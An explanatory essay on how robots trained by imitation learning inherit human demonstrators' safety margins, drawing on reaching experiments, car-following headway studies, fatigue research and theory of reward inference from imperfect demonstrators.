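# Inheriting the safety margins of human demonstrators

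## Safety margins and learning from demonstration

Imitation learning methods train a machine on recordings of someone performing a task, instead of giving it hand-written rules or a stated objective. Engineers use them for robot arms and driving systems, largely because people find many tasks easier to show than to write down. The recordings also capture how much space and time that person left and how slowly they moved, and a machine trained on them tends to copy these habits.

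Suppose two operators use the same joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a full glass of water past an obstacle on a table. Neither ever touches the obstacle or spills. The first operator usually keeps the glass 5 cm from the obstacle, and the second usually keeps it 12 cm away. An engineer then trains the arm on both sets of recordings. The arm must also keep some distance from the obstacle, but nothing in the recordings marks either operator's distance as the right one.

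### From recordings to a policy

A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour trains a machine. The two operators control the arm through an interface (teleoperation) while a computer logs the sensor readings and each person's commands. Training turns these logs into a policy, a rule that maps the machine's observations to its next action.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats the job as prediction: given this situation, what did the demonstrator do? Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

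$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, a is an action the demonstrator took, h is the history up to that moment, g is the task, and π is the policy with its adjustable parameters θ. The loss falls as the policy assigns higher probability to the recorded actions. The formula has no term for water, obstacles or damage, so a detour that protects the glass affects the loss in the same way as one made out of habit.

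When one operator passes an obstacle at 5 cm and another at 12 cm, the distance the arm keeps depends on the kind of policy. A policy that gives a single answer per situation, fitted by squared error to equal numbers of recordings from each person, settles near the average of 8.5 cm, which neither operator chose. A policy that can represent several answers may pass at 5 cm on one run and 12 cm on the next. Averaging these two distances is harmless in itself, but averaging would be harmful if one operator went round the obstacle on the left and the other on the right. Gao and colleagues make the same point about a cup that some people grasp by the handle and others by the rim.

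Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goals behind a demonstrator's actions. It searches for a reward, a numerical score, under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best choice or close to it, and the machine then finds its own way to a high score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) motivates this approach by noting that the best policy for the expert may not be the best one for a machine with different dynamics, shape or capabilities. For safety margins, this means that a steadier machine could in principle keep the operators' aims and shorten their detour. The goals are difficult to identify, however, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since no action then scores higher than any other.

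Constraint inference estimates what the demonstrator treated as forbidden. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it on a grid. The learner plans the shortest path to the goal, compares it with the expert's longer one, and marks the area that only its own path crossed as off limits. It repeats these steps until the two paths agree. Places that the expert avoided for no good reason are therefore forbidden along with the dangerous ones. For the glass, a forbidden zone consistent with both operators can extend at most 5 cm from the obstacle, whereas the second operator's recordings alone would allow one of 12 cm. Liu and colleagues also point out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most such methods assume that the reward is known.

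### Five sources of a margin

A safety margin is the distance, time or slowness that a person keeps beyond the minimum needed to avoid harm. For the glass it is a distance in centimetres, and for a car it is often a time headway, the seconds between the vehicle ahead and the following vehicle passing the same point. In both cases an observer measures a single number, which can have five sources. The split below is invented, but it adds up to the margins the two operators kept.

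| Source | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| The real hazard | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| Allowance for the person's own error | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Limits of the equipment | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Taste or habit | 0 cm | 4 cm |
| Usual margin | 5 cm | 12 cm |
| Variation from one attempt to the next | ±1 cm | ±3 cm |

The real hazard is the danger that remains no matter who carries the glass, such as water slopping over the rim or someone nudging the obstacle. It changes with circumstances. In an example from Liu and colleagues, cars merging on a highway can keep a smaller gap in slow, dense traffic and good weather than at speed in bad weather. The hazard also includes surprises that never came up during training, and clearance that looks unnecessary in training may protect against them. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) compares robot arms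 that learned by trial and error, without demonstrations, to pass a pillar of 30 mm radius. Arms given an extra reward for keeping away from it left 46–48 mm of clearance, while the others left 8–10 mm. When the pillar's radius grew by only 5 mm and the arm could not observe the change, one of the narrow-clearance groups finished safely in 69% of cases.

People also allow for their own error. Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney (2012), in *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, describe someone reaching past a hot cup of coffee to hit a key on a laptop. The hand never goes exactly where planned, so the sensible path bends away from the cup, by an amount that depends on how unsteady the hand is and how bad a spill would be. Pedestrians seem to do something similar. *Drivers' decision-making when attempting to cross an intersection* recounts an earlier experiment in which adults crossed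 the road through smaller gaps in traffic than children would accept, and attributes the difference to children not walking at a steady speed.

Adding an allowance for hazard to an allowance for error is a simplification, because the two interact. The same unsteadiness calls for more room when a collision would do more harm, and a person who never erred would need no margin however fragile the glass. Still, *Perceptual uncertainty and action consequences independently affect hand movements* reports that poor vision and serious consequences for mistakes had separate effects on how people moved a hand over low obstacles. This gives some support to adding the two allowances, at least for obstacles of up to about 3 cm.

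Equipment adds its own margin. According to *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025), most teleoperation interfaces make it hard to demonstrate holding an exact orientation, although this is trivial for the robot. Keeping a glass upright requires this kind of motion. An operator struggling to keep the glass level with a joystick has less attention left for the obstacle and may well steer wide of it. Equipment also slows people down. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that people move a robot through an interface more slowly than they move a handheld gripper.

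Demonstrators' safety margins also reflect taste or habit. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024), people taught a robot to keep out of the space in front of its operator, and the robot learned to avoid a wider area than the researchers' definition of the task required. The researchers attributed this to a preference for having the robot further away. Such preferences may partly reflect a stable personal trait. Kangur, Billino and Hesse (2017), in *Keeping Safe*, found that people who swerved more around obstacles when grasping also looked longer at obstacles when walking down a cluttered hallway. A robot can easily inherit such a style. Pairet, Ardón and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Generalisation of Primitives Skills Towards Robust Dual-arm Manipulation*, fitted a robot's obstacle avoidance to human demonstrations with two constants, one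 for how abruptly it turns away and one for how sensitive it is to the obstacle. A teacher's caution or boldness would affect both.

The remaining variation is between one attempt and the next. The second operator may leave 10 cm in one recording and 14 cm in another for no reason.

### Caution, inconsistency, fatigue and skill

The usual complaints about demonstrators correspond only loosely to these sources. A skill gap mostly increases the allowances for error and awkward equipment, but a beginner who does not know how unsteady they are may leave too little room. The first operator, who leaves 5 cm, could be an expert or someone who has been lucky so far. A skill gap can also be mistaken for an intention. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a user who tilts the cup while teaching a robot to carry coffee. The user may have meant to tilt it, or may have been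 unable to keep it level with those controls.

Fatigue falls mainly under the person's own error, though it probably also makes their attempts vary more. Some drivers may also compensate for tiredness by leaving a longer gap. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* describes a longer headway as a "time margin" that lets the driver track the car ahead less closely and so with less effort. That argument is about attention, and applying it to tired drivers is a plausible guess.

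Some of the inconsistency in demonstrations has a cause that is missing from the machine's observations. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) argues that when operators respond to cues the policy does not receive, demonstrations that were consistent for the operator can look inconsistent in the policy's data. If the second operator left 14 cm whenever a colleague stood behind the obstacle, and the arm's camera did not cover that spot, the operator was adding the extra centimetres in response to a real hazard. An engineer who smoothed them out as scatter would remove the most carefully considered part of the demonstration.

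Excess caution is the part of a margin that the task does not need when the learner performs it with its own abilities. It is not a source of the margin. It cannot be determined from the demonstrator alone, because the same 12 cm may include a lot of excess caution for one machine and none for another.

### What the learner should reproduce

Each part of a margin is therefore either specification, which the learner should reproduce, or noise, which it should discard. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls the general version of this problem, deciding which aspects of the expert's behaviour are relevant, a central challenge of imitation learning. Much of the field has not addressed it. Recent systems that imitate large sets of demonstrations are all built on the assumption that the demonstrations are worth imitating, according to *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), even though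 studies of human data document large differences between operators.

Put precisely, the question is which parts of a demonstrator's margin a learner should reproduce when its senses, reactions and precision differ from the demonstrator's. The hazard stays, apart from any share that better sensors remove. The person's allowance for error should go, and an allowance for the machine's own error should take its place. The joystick's share goes with the joystick. Taste is the awkward one. If the second operator's 4 cm reflect what people sitting at the table find comfortable, they are part of the job, whereas if they reflect that operator's private habit, they are not. The recording looks identical in both cases. Written out, the margin the learner needs is

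needed margin = hazard + learner's own error + any taste worth keeping

and whatever the copied margin contains beyond this is excess caution. If the copied margin is smaller than the sum, the machine is running too close.

Both failures follow from the invented figures. In a kitchen where nobody cares about the 4 cm of habit, a precise arm that needs 1 cm for its own error needs 3 cm in all. Copying the second operator gives it 9 cm of excess caution, which lengthens its path on every trip and rules out a gap it could safely use. An arm with a worn joint and a slow camera needs 6 cm for its own error and 8 cm in all. Copying the first operator's 5 cm leaves it 3 cm short, although every demonstration was safe. The average of 8.5 cm is enough for this arm only by luck, since the averaging took no account of the arm.

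Versions of both failures occur in practice. Moon and colleagues describe policies that learn their operators' hesitations along with the task and often run more slowly than necessary. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) reports the opposite problem in a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, that learned by behaviour cloning from demonstrations collected in simulation. It avoided every obstacle in 41% of simulated flights and 25% of real ones. The researchers suspect that mismatches between the simulator and the real world added uncertainty, which would mean that the real aircraft needed more room than the copied behaviour provided.

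One engineering response is to recalculate the margin for the machine doing the task. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an arm carry a cup past an obstacle, a task similar to the glass example. Their method infers a required clearance from the demonstrations, and the planner then adds an allowance calculated from the machine's own prediction errors. This accounts for the learner's error but does not remove the demonstrator's. If a person had left extra room for a shaky hand, the inferred clearance would include that room, and the planner would add a second allowance to it. The inferred clearance was also off by 3 cm in simulation and 4.5 cm on the real arm, a large part of the difference between the two operators' margins.

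Several kinds of evidence bear on how to divide a margin among its sources. Laboratory experiments can vary hazard and human error separately, but they study only the person, not a machine that learns from the person. Theory can prove what a learner could in principle distinguish, but only under assumptions about people that may not hold. Robot experiments show which margins a policy actually learns, though mostly on small tasks with few operators. Road data and takeovers, in which a human supervisor takes control from a machine, show margins under real working conditions, but with all their sources mixed. Supervisors also differ from one another. In *I3L* (2026), one of three operators had an intervention share of about 35% in the first round of corrections, and the other two about 16%. Passenger preferences and legal standards can establish which margins people want or may demand, but not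 how much room a given machine needs to avoid a collision.

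## Experiments on how people set their own margins

In laboratory reaching tasks, researchers have compared people's behaviour with calculations of how much room an unsteady hand needs. The evidence from driving simulators and real roads is less tidy, but it also bears on how closely a person's margin follows their ability.

### The best margin for an unsteady hand

Suppose that someone carries a glass past an obstacle. Each centimetre of detour costs 1 unit of time and effort, and a collision costs 100. The hand's error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with spread s, so the hand strays from the planned path by less than s about two-thirds of the time. The person collides when the hand strays towards the obstacle by more than the planned margin m. The expected cost of a trip is

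$$\text{cost}(m) = m + 100 \times P(\text{error} > m)$$

A wider margin raises the first term and lowers the second. The cost is lowest at the point where a little more detour costs exactly as much as it saves in expected collisions. For a normal distribution, this happens at

$$m^{*} = s\sqrt{2\ln\frac{100}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

The table applies the formula to a person with a spread of 2 cm and to two machines that might learn from that person.

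| | Precise machine | Person | Imprecise machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of error | 0.5 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| Best margin | 1.5 cm | 4.9 cm | 8.6 cm |
| Collisions at the best margin | 0.15% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Cost per trip at the best margin | 1.6 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Collisions at 4.9 cm | almost none | 0.7% | 11% |
| Cost per trip at 4.9 cm | 4.9 | 5.6 | 16 |

Copying the person's 4.9 cm margin triples the precise machine's cost. With the same margin, the imprecise machine collides on about 11% of trips, compared with 0.7% for the person.

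The best margin grows more slowly than the spread. When the spread is eight times as large, the best margin is less than six times as large, so an unsteady person who chooses the best margin still collides more often than a steady person who does the same. A wide margin therefore doesn't prove that a demonstrator is safe.

An observer who knows only the margin cannot tell whether a person cares more about collisions or has a shakier hand. If a collision meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the person with a 2 cm spread should leave 6.5 cm. Someone with a 2.8 cm spread who put the loss at 100 should leave the same margin.

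The calculation assumes that people know their own spread. If the person in the table believed it was 1 cm, they would leave a margin of 2.7 cm and collide on about 9% of trips. If they believed it was 4 cm, they would leave 8.6 cm and almost never collide. Overconfidence raises the cost of a trip from 5.6 to 11.4 units, while underconfidence raises it only to 8.6.

### Reaching past a penalty

In 2003 Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy built an experiment around this kind of calculation. Participants had a fraction of a second to touch a small disc on a screen. Hitting it earned them money, but hitting a second disc that partly overlapped it cost them money. Hurried touches scatter, so anyone who aims at the centre of the target will sometimes hit the penalty disc. Participants aimed away from the penalty disc, and further away when the penalty was larger. Their shifts were close to those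 that would have earned each of them the most, given their own scatter.

Hudson and colleagues extended the idea to obstacles. Seven people each made 1,080 reaches for a target on a screen, with 600 milliseconds per reach and an invisible barrier blocking part of the way. They earned two points for hitting the target and lost one, two or five for passing through the barrier, with each point worth a cent. People swung wider when the penalty was larger, and their average clearances favoured, by odds of about 20 to 1, the hypothesis that people plan for the highest expected gain. Clearance did not drift over a block of 30 reaches, so people do not seem to have found it by trial and error.

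Wider swings were less accurate, both at the barrier and at the target. The glass calculation omits this effect because it treats the spread as fixed. For a human arm, part of the extra room only offsets the extra error that the wider swing causes.

When the most profitable detour was very large, people swung only a little more than half as far as they should have and passed too close to the barrier. Hudson and colleagues suggest that people may have given up some money to avoid the effort of a long, fast swing. If so, a motor-driven arm that copied them would inherit too small a margin for a reason unrelated to the obstacle or the arm.

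The comparison with the best clearance used averages over all seven people, so it is good evidence that people's margins suit human scatter in general, but weaker evidence that the least steady person left the most room. *Perceptual uncertainty and action consequences independently affect hand movements* varied people's uncertainty directly. Participants viewed an obstacle with one eye or both, then moved a hand over it without being able to see. Because the researchers controlled how well people could see the obstacle, the effect on their movements cannot come from cautious people happening to have worse eyesight.

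People also adjust their speed to their own accuracy. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, had people reach for a target whose value fell steadily to zero. A faster reach earned more if it hit but was more likely to miss, so the best speed depended on how much accuracy each person lost by hurrying. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from the best possible.

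Even so, people can have an inaccurate picture of their own errors. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, trained people to hit a circular target on a touch screen, then showed them pairs of targets that differed in size and shape and asked which would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, but almost everyone chose as if the scatter were the same in all directions. Showing people their errors may not help much. Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, found that people who planned poorly did not improve after seeing their own scatter.

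People may therefore set good margins in familiar movements such as reaching but poor ones elsewhere, for example when they steer a robot arm with a joystick they have never used.

### Headway and braking skill

A driver following another car faces a similar choice, measured in seconds. Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h, the car ahead brakes, and the follower brakes in the same way one second later. The gap shrinks by the distance the follower covers in that second, about 28 m, so a time headway of one second is just enough to avoid a collision. A driver who takes longer to reach the necessary braking force needs a longer headway.

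Van Winsum's (1996) doctoral thesis, *From adaptive control to adaptive driver behaviour*, proposes that drivers choose their speed and headway to suit how well they steer and brake. The thesis tested this idea on bends in a driving simulator. Both the sharpness of the bend and the driver's steering ability affected the speed that drivers chose, but the minimum time left before the car would cross the inner edge of the lane stayed constant. This suggests that a driving system would do better to copy drivers' time to the lane edge than their speed, because the drivers had that time in common, while their speed depended on how well each of them could steer.

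Van Winsum and Heino (1996) studied headway in a simulator with 54 drivers. The car ahead drove at constant speeds between 40 and 70 km/h, and each driver kept nearly the same headway at every speed. Headway varied much more between drivers than it did for any one driver. When the car ahead slowed down, drivers who followed closely braked harder than the others. *Preferred or Adopted Time Headway?*, a later paper that reviews this work, adds that close followers also matched their braking better to the urgency of the situation.

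Van Winsum acknowledges in the thesis that, in such a comparison, close following could be producing the skilful braking instead of resulting from it. A driver who follows closely has less time when the car ahead brakes, and so has to brake hard and precisely. Van Winsum and Brouwer (1997), in *Time headway in car following and operational performance during unexpected braking*, measured preferred headway and braking skill independently in 16 experienced drivers. They separated reaction time from the movement of the foot on the brake and the corrections that follow. Drivers who carried out the braking movement less efficiently preferred longer headways, and the relationship was strong.

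Reaction time seems to have little effect on the headway drivers choose. In another of the thesis's experiments, 78 drivers had to brake as fast as possible when the car ahead did. The closest-following third of drivers kept an average headway of 1.58 seconds and the furthest-following third kept 3.16 seconds, but the two groups reacted about equally fast. Close followers had an advantage only in carrying out the braking movement, and only when they did not know in advance whether or how hard the car ahead would brake.

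The link extends beyond braking. Van Winsum (1998), in *Preferred time headway in car-following and individual differences in perceptual-motor skills*, tested 18 people in a simulator. Those who preferred longer headways made larger steering errors on a winding road and were worse at keeping a constant distance behind a car whose speed varied between 80 and 100 km/h. They also braked in much the same way whether a collision was close or some way off. The steering result weakens the objection about cause and effect, because following closely might train someone to brake well but is unlikely to train them to steer round a bend.

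The evidence is narrower than the number of experiments suggests. Van Winsum took part in all of them, they all used simulators, and two of the main results come from samples of 16 and 18 people. One of the thesis's five headway experiments failed to show the predicted difference between close and distant followers. Van Winsum attributed this to drivers being startled or unusually alert, and a redesigned experiment did show the difference. *Preferred or Adopted Time Headway?* notes that thrill-seeking drivers also tend to leave shorter gaps, so personality is a rival explanation. Skill probably accounts for some of a driver's headway, but it may not account for all of it.

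### Headway on real roads and in fog

Headway is less regular on real roads than in the simulator. Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald (2009), in *Determinants of Following Headway in Congested Traffic*, recorded six people driving an instrumented car on a motorway and an urban main road in and around Southampton, England. They also recorded 123 other drivers who happened to follow the car. On the motorway, the six drivers' average headways ranged from 0.80 to 1.71 seconds. Averaged over all six, headway was roughly constant above 54 km/h, as in the simulator, and grew longer at lower speeds, but individual drivers departed from this pattern in different ways.

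The researchers could compare five of the six drivers on two drives along the urban road, weeks apart and in nominally identical conditions. Four of them left 0.18 to 0.27 seconds more headway on the second drive, even after the researchers allowed for speed and the type of vehicle ahead. At 113 km/h, the motorway speed limit, that would be 5.7–8.6 m. The researchers doubted that this was because the drivers were still getting used to the car, since each had already driven it three times.

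These shifts are small compared with the differences between people, whose average headways on the urban road ranged from 1.06 to 2.54 seconds. Headway is therefore stable enough to tell many drivers apart. But a recording from a single day could still misstate a driver's usual gap by several metres, and a learner given only that recording could not detect that the day was unusual.

The drivers also followed trucks and vans more closely than they followed cars, by 0.03 to 0.39 seconds on average. One would expect them to leave more room behind a truck, because it hides the traffic further ahead and so gives the follower less warning. Trucks usually cannot stop as quickly as cars, which may justify part of the difference. A driving system that copied the habit would still leave shorter gaps behind the vehicles that block more of its cameras' view.

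Following closely in fog can keep the car ahead visible, even though it looks reckless. Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012), in *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?*, cite motorway measurements from 1980 in which about 30% of vehicles kept a headway of less than 2 seconds when visibility fell to 150 m, about 2.5 times the share in clear weather. To find out why, they had 27 people follow a car in a simulator. When that car held a constant 80 km/h, participants stayed an average of 59 m behind it in clear weather (about 2.7 seconds) and 26 m in fog (about 1.2 seconds). The simulated fog hid the car beyond about 35 m, so most people were staying just close enough to see it.

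In other drives, a controller set the distance and the participants only steered. They rated how much risk they felt, from 0% to 100%, at each of seven distances. In clear weather, the average rating fell from 69% at 6 m to 20% at 26 m and 5% at 161 m. In fog, it fell from 72% at 6 m to 28% at 26 m, but rose again to 38% at 81 m, where the car ahead was out of sight. In fog, participants also turned the wheel about twice as much at 161 m as at 21 m, which suggests that they used the car ahead, when they could see it, as a guide to where the road went.

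Saffarian and colleagues conclude that close following in fog is not irrational, and that drivers should slow down instead of dropping back. The steering result supports this conclusion more firmly than the risk ratings do, because the rise in felt risk beyond the visible range was only borderline significant, and felt risk is not the same as actual risk. The instructions also told participants to follow the car ahead, which gave them a reason to keep it in sight. One participant ignored this, drove at about 40 km/h to be able to stop for an obstacle, and ended up about 4.5 km behind.

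Whether or not this habit is good for people, it addresses a limit of human eyesight. A vehicle that measures distance by radar and can locate its lane without seeing another car doesn't need tail lights 26 m ahead to guide its steering. If it copied the human gap, it would cut its clear-weather headway by more than half with no benefit.

### Working through a delay

Equipment can also limit how fast people work. In the 1960s, the engineer William Ferrell studied people who controlled a remote mechanical arm through a transmission delay, so they saw the result of each movement late. They settled into a pattern now known as "move and wait", in which they made a short movement, then stopped until the delayed picture caught up before making the next one. Longer delays made the task take longer because people waited after every movement.

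The pattern makes sense because working more slowly improves accuracy when the picture is delayed. If an arm moves at 4 cm per second and the picture is half a second old, the arm is 2 cm beyond where the operator sees it. An operator who keeps moving at that speed needs an extra 2 cm of clearance in the direction of travel. Slowing to 1 cm per second reduces the extra clearance to 0.5 cm. An operator who stops after each movement and waits for the picture to update can work close to the obstacle, because the picture is correct when they decide on the next movement. However, ten movements made this way include at least 5 seconds of waiting.

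The same delay can therefore affect different operators' recordings in quite different ways. An engineer who compared only their distances from the obstacle might judge the operator who moves and waits to be the boldest, when that operator has allowed for the delay entirely by taking more time.

A policy running on the robot may receive its camera images almost at once. It would then need the pauses and extra clearance only to allow for any time it takes to compute each action.

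### Tired drivers

Fatigue changes a person's ability within a day, and its effects on lane keeping and reactions are fairly consistent. *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving* measured weaving as the standard deviation of the car's position across the lane. On the road, a night without sleep increased this by 2.76 cm. The effect was clear on average but modest for any individual, since a rested driver's weaving could differ by up to about 4 cm between a morning and an afternoon drive. In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers*, another on-road experiment, drivers were three times as likely to stray from the centre of the lane after a night without sleep, and the likelihood grew with driving time.

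Losing only part of a night's sleep also delayed drivers' first response to a hazard by 25–44% in *Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Braking Response of Drivers* (Mahajan and Velaga, 2020). In unfamiliar situations, driving experience did not make up for the lost sleep.

Tired drivers need a longer headway, but the evidence is divided on whether they keep one. In *Effects of Fatigue on Driver Behavior in Urban and Highway Environments*, Oikonomou, Paschalidis and colleagues tested 35 drivers aged 18–30 in a simulator, once after adequate sleep and once after a night without any. Without sleep, the drivers reacted 0.226 seconds more slowly, drove about 7 km/h faster and followed about 20 m closer, which the researchers report as a 15.5% reduction in distance. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 6 m in the extra 0.226 seconds, so these drivers followed more closely when they needed more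 distance.

Every participant drove rested first and sleepless second, so some of the faster and closer driving may reflect growing familiarity with the simulator. Familiarity would not explain the slower reactions, however. The drivers in *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving* drove more slowly on real roads after a night without sleep. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports signs that some tired drivers speed up and follow more closely, which makes the task more demanding, while others slow down and leave more room.

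Van Winsum's theory may reconcile these findings. It predicts that drivers add margin when they notice that their driving has got worse and are free to set their own pace. Alcohol appears to prevent this adjustment. Mild fatigue may too, since Oikonomou and colleagues report that drivers with mild symptoms tended to underestimate them and drove more aggressively. Time pressure can have a similar effect. In a simulator experiment on prolonged driving, people widened their safety margins as they tired, but instructions to keep to a schedule disrupted the change. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm Van Winsum's explanation, but they do show that fatigue does not always add the same amount of caution.

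In the glass example, suppose that tiredness raises the person's spread from 2 cm to 3 cm. The best margin rises from 4.9 cm to 6.8 cm, so a person who notices the change will record demonstrations with 1.9 cm of extra room that a steady machine does not need. A person who does not notice will keep aiming for 4.9 cm and will collide on about 5% of attempts. If an engineer deletes the collisions before training, the remaining attempts will have an average clearance of about 5.2 cm, which is close to a rested person's.

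## Theory: telling a demonstrator's aims from errors and hidden knowledge

Inverse reinforcement learning can separate a demonstrator's aims from their errors only if it has a rule that connects what people want with what they do. The usual rule allows for random error but not for a steady habit of leaving too much room.

### The exponential noise model

The standard assumption is that people mostly choose good actions and sometimes choose worse ones. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality and write it as

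$$P(\text{behaviour}) \propto \exp(b \times \text{reward})$$

The number b sets how reliably a person picks the better option. When b = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option. If one option's reward is 1 unit higher than another's, the person picks the better one about 2.7 times as often when b = 1 and about 20 times as often when b = 3.

A learner looks for the rewards that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Suppose an operator steers a robot arm past a colleague 100 times, passing at 1 m on 80 trips, at 0.7 m on 10 and at 1.3 m on 10. With b = 1, the best fit makes the reward for 1 m higher than the other two by ln(80/10), or 2.1 units, and the 20 trips at other distances count as errors. If the operator had passed at 1 m on 98 trips and at each other distance once, the gap would be 4.6 units, because the learner infers a stronger preference from a more consistent habit.

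The same happens with the glass of water. If reward falls with the square of the distance from some ideal clearance, the formula produces a bell curve centred on that ideal. The second operator kept 12 cm away, give or take 3 cm. A learner would treat only the 3 cm as error and the whole 12 cm as a goal, although 10 cm of it came from the operator's own mistakes, the joystick and habit.

A learner that also simulates the consequences of each action could attribute part of this to an unsteady hand, but it would have to know how unsteady the hand was. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models of human behaviour is robust to errors in the assumed dynamics (what happens after each action). According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), for a very wide class of models, even a tiny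 error of this kind removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. A wrong value of b does not remove that guarantee. Sensitivity to the dynamics is a problem for safety margins because shaky hands and exaggerated fears both change the dynamics that a person plans for.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct cases in which a slightly wrong model of the person leads to a very wrong inferred reward, but they consider these contrived. They prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, under a smoothness condition that many natural biases seem to satisfy. Their proof assumes that only one reward fits the data, so it does not cover cases where several explanations fit equally well.

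### Why behaviour alone does not reveal aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study that problem directly in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills, false beliefs and biases. The learner observes only the behaviour and has to work out both the reward and the planner. The argument has four steps.

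1. **Any reward fits any behaviour.** Take any reward at all and pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. The pair fits perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings would not help.

2. **Some absurd explanations are among the simplest.** Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Running a planner on a reward produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they did, down to the last detail. In the third, the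 person wants to avoid everything they did and always picks the worst action.

3. **Every explanation has an equally simple opposite.** Reverse both the reward and the planner, and the behaviour stays the same. An operator who competently avoids a colleague is about as simple to describe as one who wants to hit the colleague and always chooses the worst way of doing so.

4. **The sensible explanation is probably more complicated.** It has to specify, for example, which dangers this operator exaggerates and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, and present it as a conjecture.

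The second and third steps assume a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. Accounting for a program's running time does not remove the problem.

Two of the absurd explanations are extreme answers to the question of whether the margin is specification or noise. One is that the operator wanted to do exactly what they did, which makes the whole margin specification. This is in effect the assumption behind behaviour cloning. The other is that the operator acted by rote, so the whole margin is noise. Neither the behaviour nor a general preference for simplicity gives a reason to choose an answer in between. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to supply assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which they call normative assumptions.

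### Three reasons for keeping 1 m away

Suppose an operator always keeps a robot arm 1 m from a colleague, although someone with steady hands and an accurate idea of the danger would need only 40 cm. There are at least three possible reasons for the extra 60 cm.

| Reason for the extra 60 cm | What is unusual about the operator | Clearance for a steady robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of closeness | Values distance for its own sake | 1 m, if respecting the dislike is part of the job |
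| Overestimated danger | Thinks the colleague is likelier to step sideways than is true | 40 cm |
| Unsteady hands | Misses the intended path by more | 40 cm |

A demonstrator's aims, errors and hidden knowledge can each produce the same recordings. Unsteady hands normally leave some scatter, but the operator may be allowing for an occasional jerk that never happened during recording.

An engineer could measure the operator's steering errors separately, for instance by having the operator steer the arm along a line on an empty table. If the errors are large enough to justify a 1 m margin, they explain all of it, provided that people leave exactly as much room as their errors require. The reaching experiments support this assumption for familiar movements, but less so for joysticks.

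To tell dislike from overestimated danger, the engineer needs a task in which they know what the operator wants. For example, the engineer could replace the colleague with a dummy that moves the same way, and set a fine for touching it that makes 40 cm the best clearance. An operator who dislikes being close to people should then move in to about 40 cm, while one who overestimates the danger from sideways steps should stay near 1 m. This test assumes that the operator judges the danger the same way with the dummy as with the colleague, and doesn't mind being close to a dummy.

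The engineer also has to know which options the operator had. Suppose the robot's software prevented it from going closer than 1 m. An operator who wanted to pass as close as possible would then choose 1 m every time, and a learner that treated closer paths as available would infer that the operator preferred to keep a distance. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, this kind of mistake pushes a learner strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

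### Modelling and learning biases

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to list the ways people are likely to go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their examples, a simulated person makes three trips through a small town to find somewhere to eat, ending up twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that allowed only for random errors inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The full model also allowed for people who give in to temptation when it is close, and it assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the café. Human judges asked to explain similar walks also favoured temptation as the explanation.

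The model handles false beliefs in the same way. Someone who sets off towards a closed noodle shop may like noodles and not know the shop is closed. An operator who overestimates the danger to a colleague also has a false belief, so a similar model could divide its probability between fear and dislike as explanations for the extra room the operator leaves. But it can assign probability only to explanations its designers included. If they left out unsteady hands, all the probability would have to go to other explanations.

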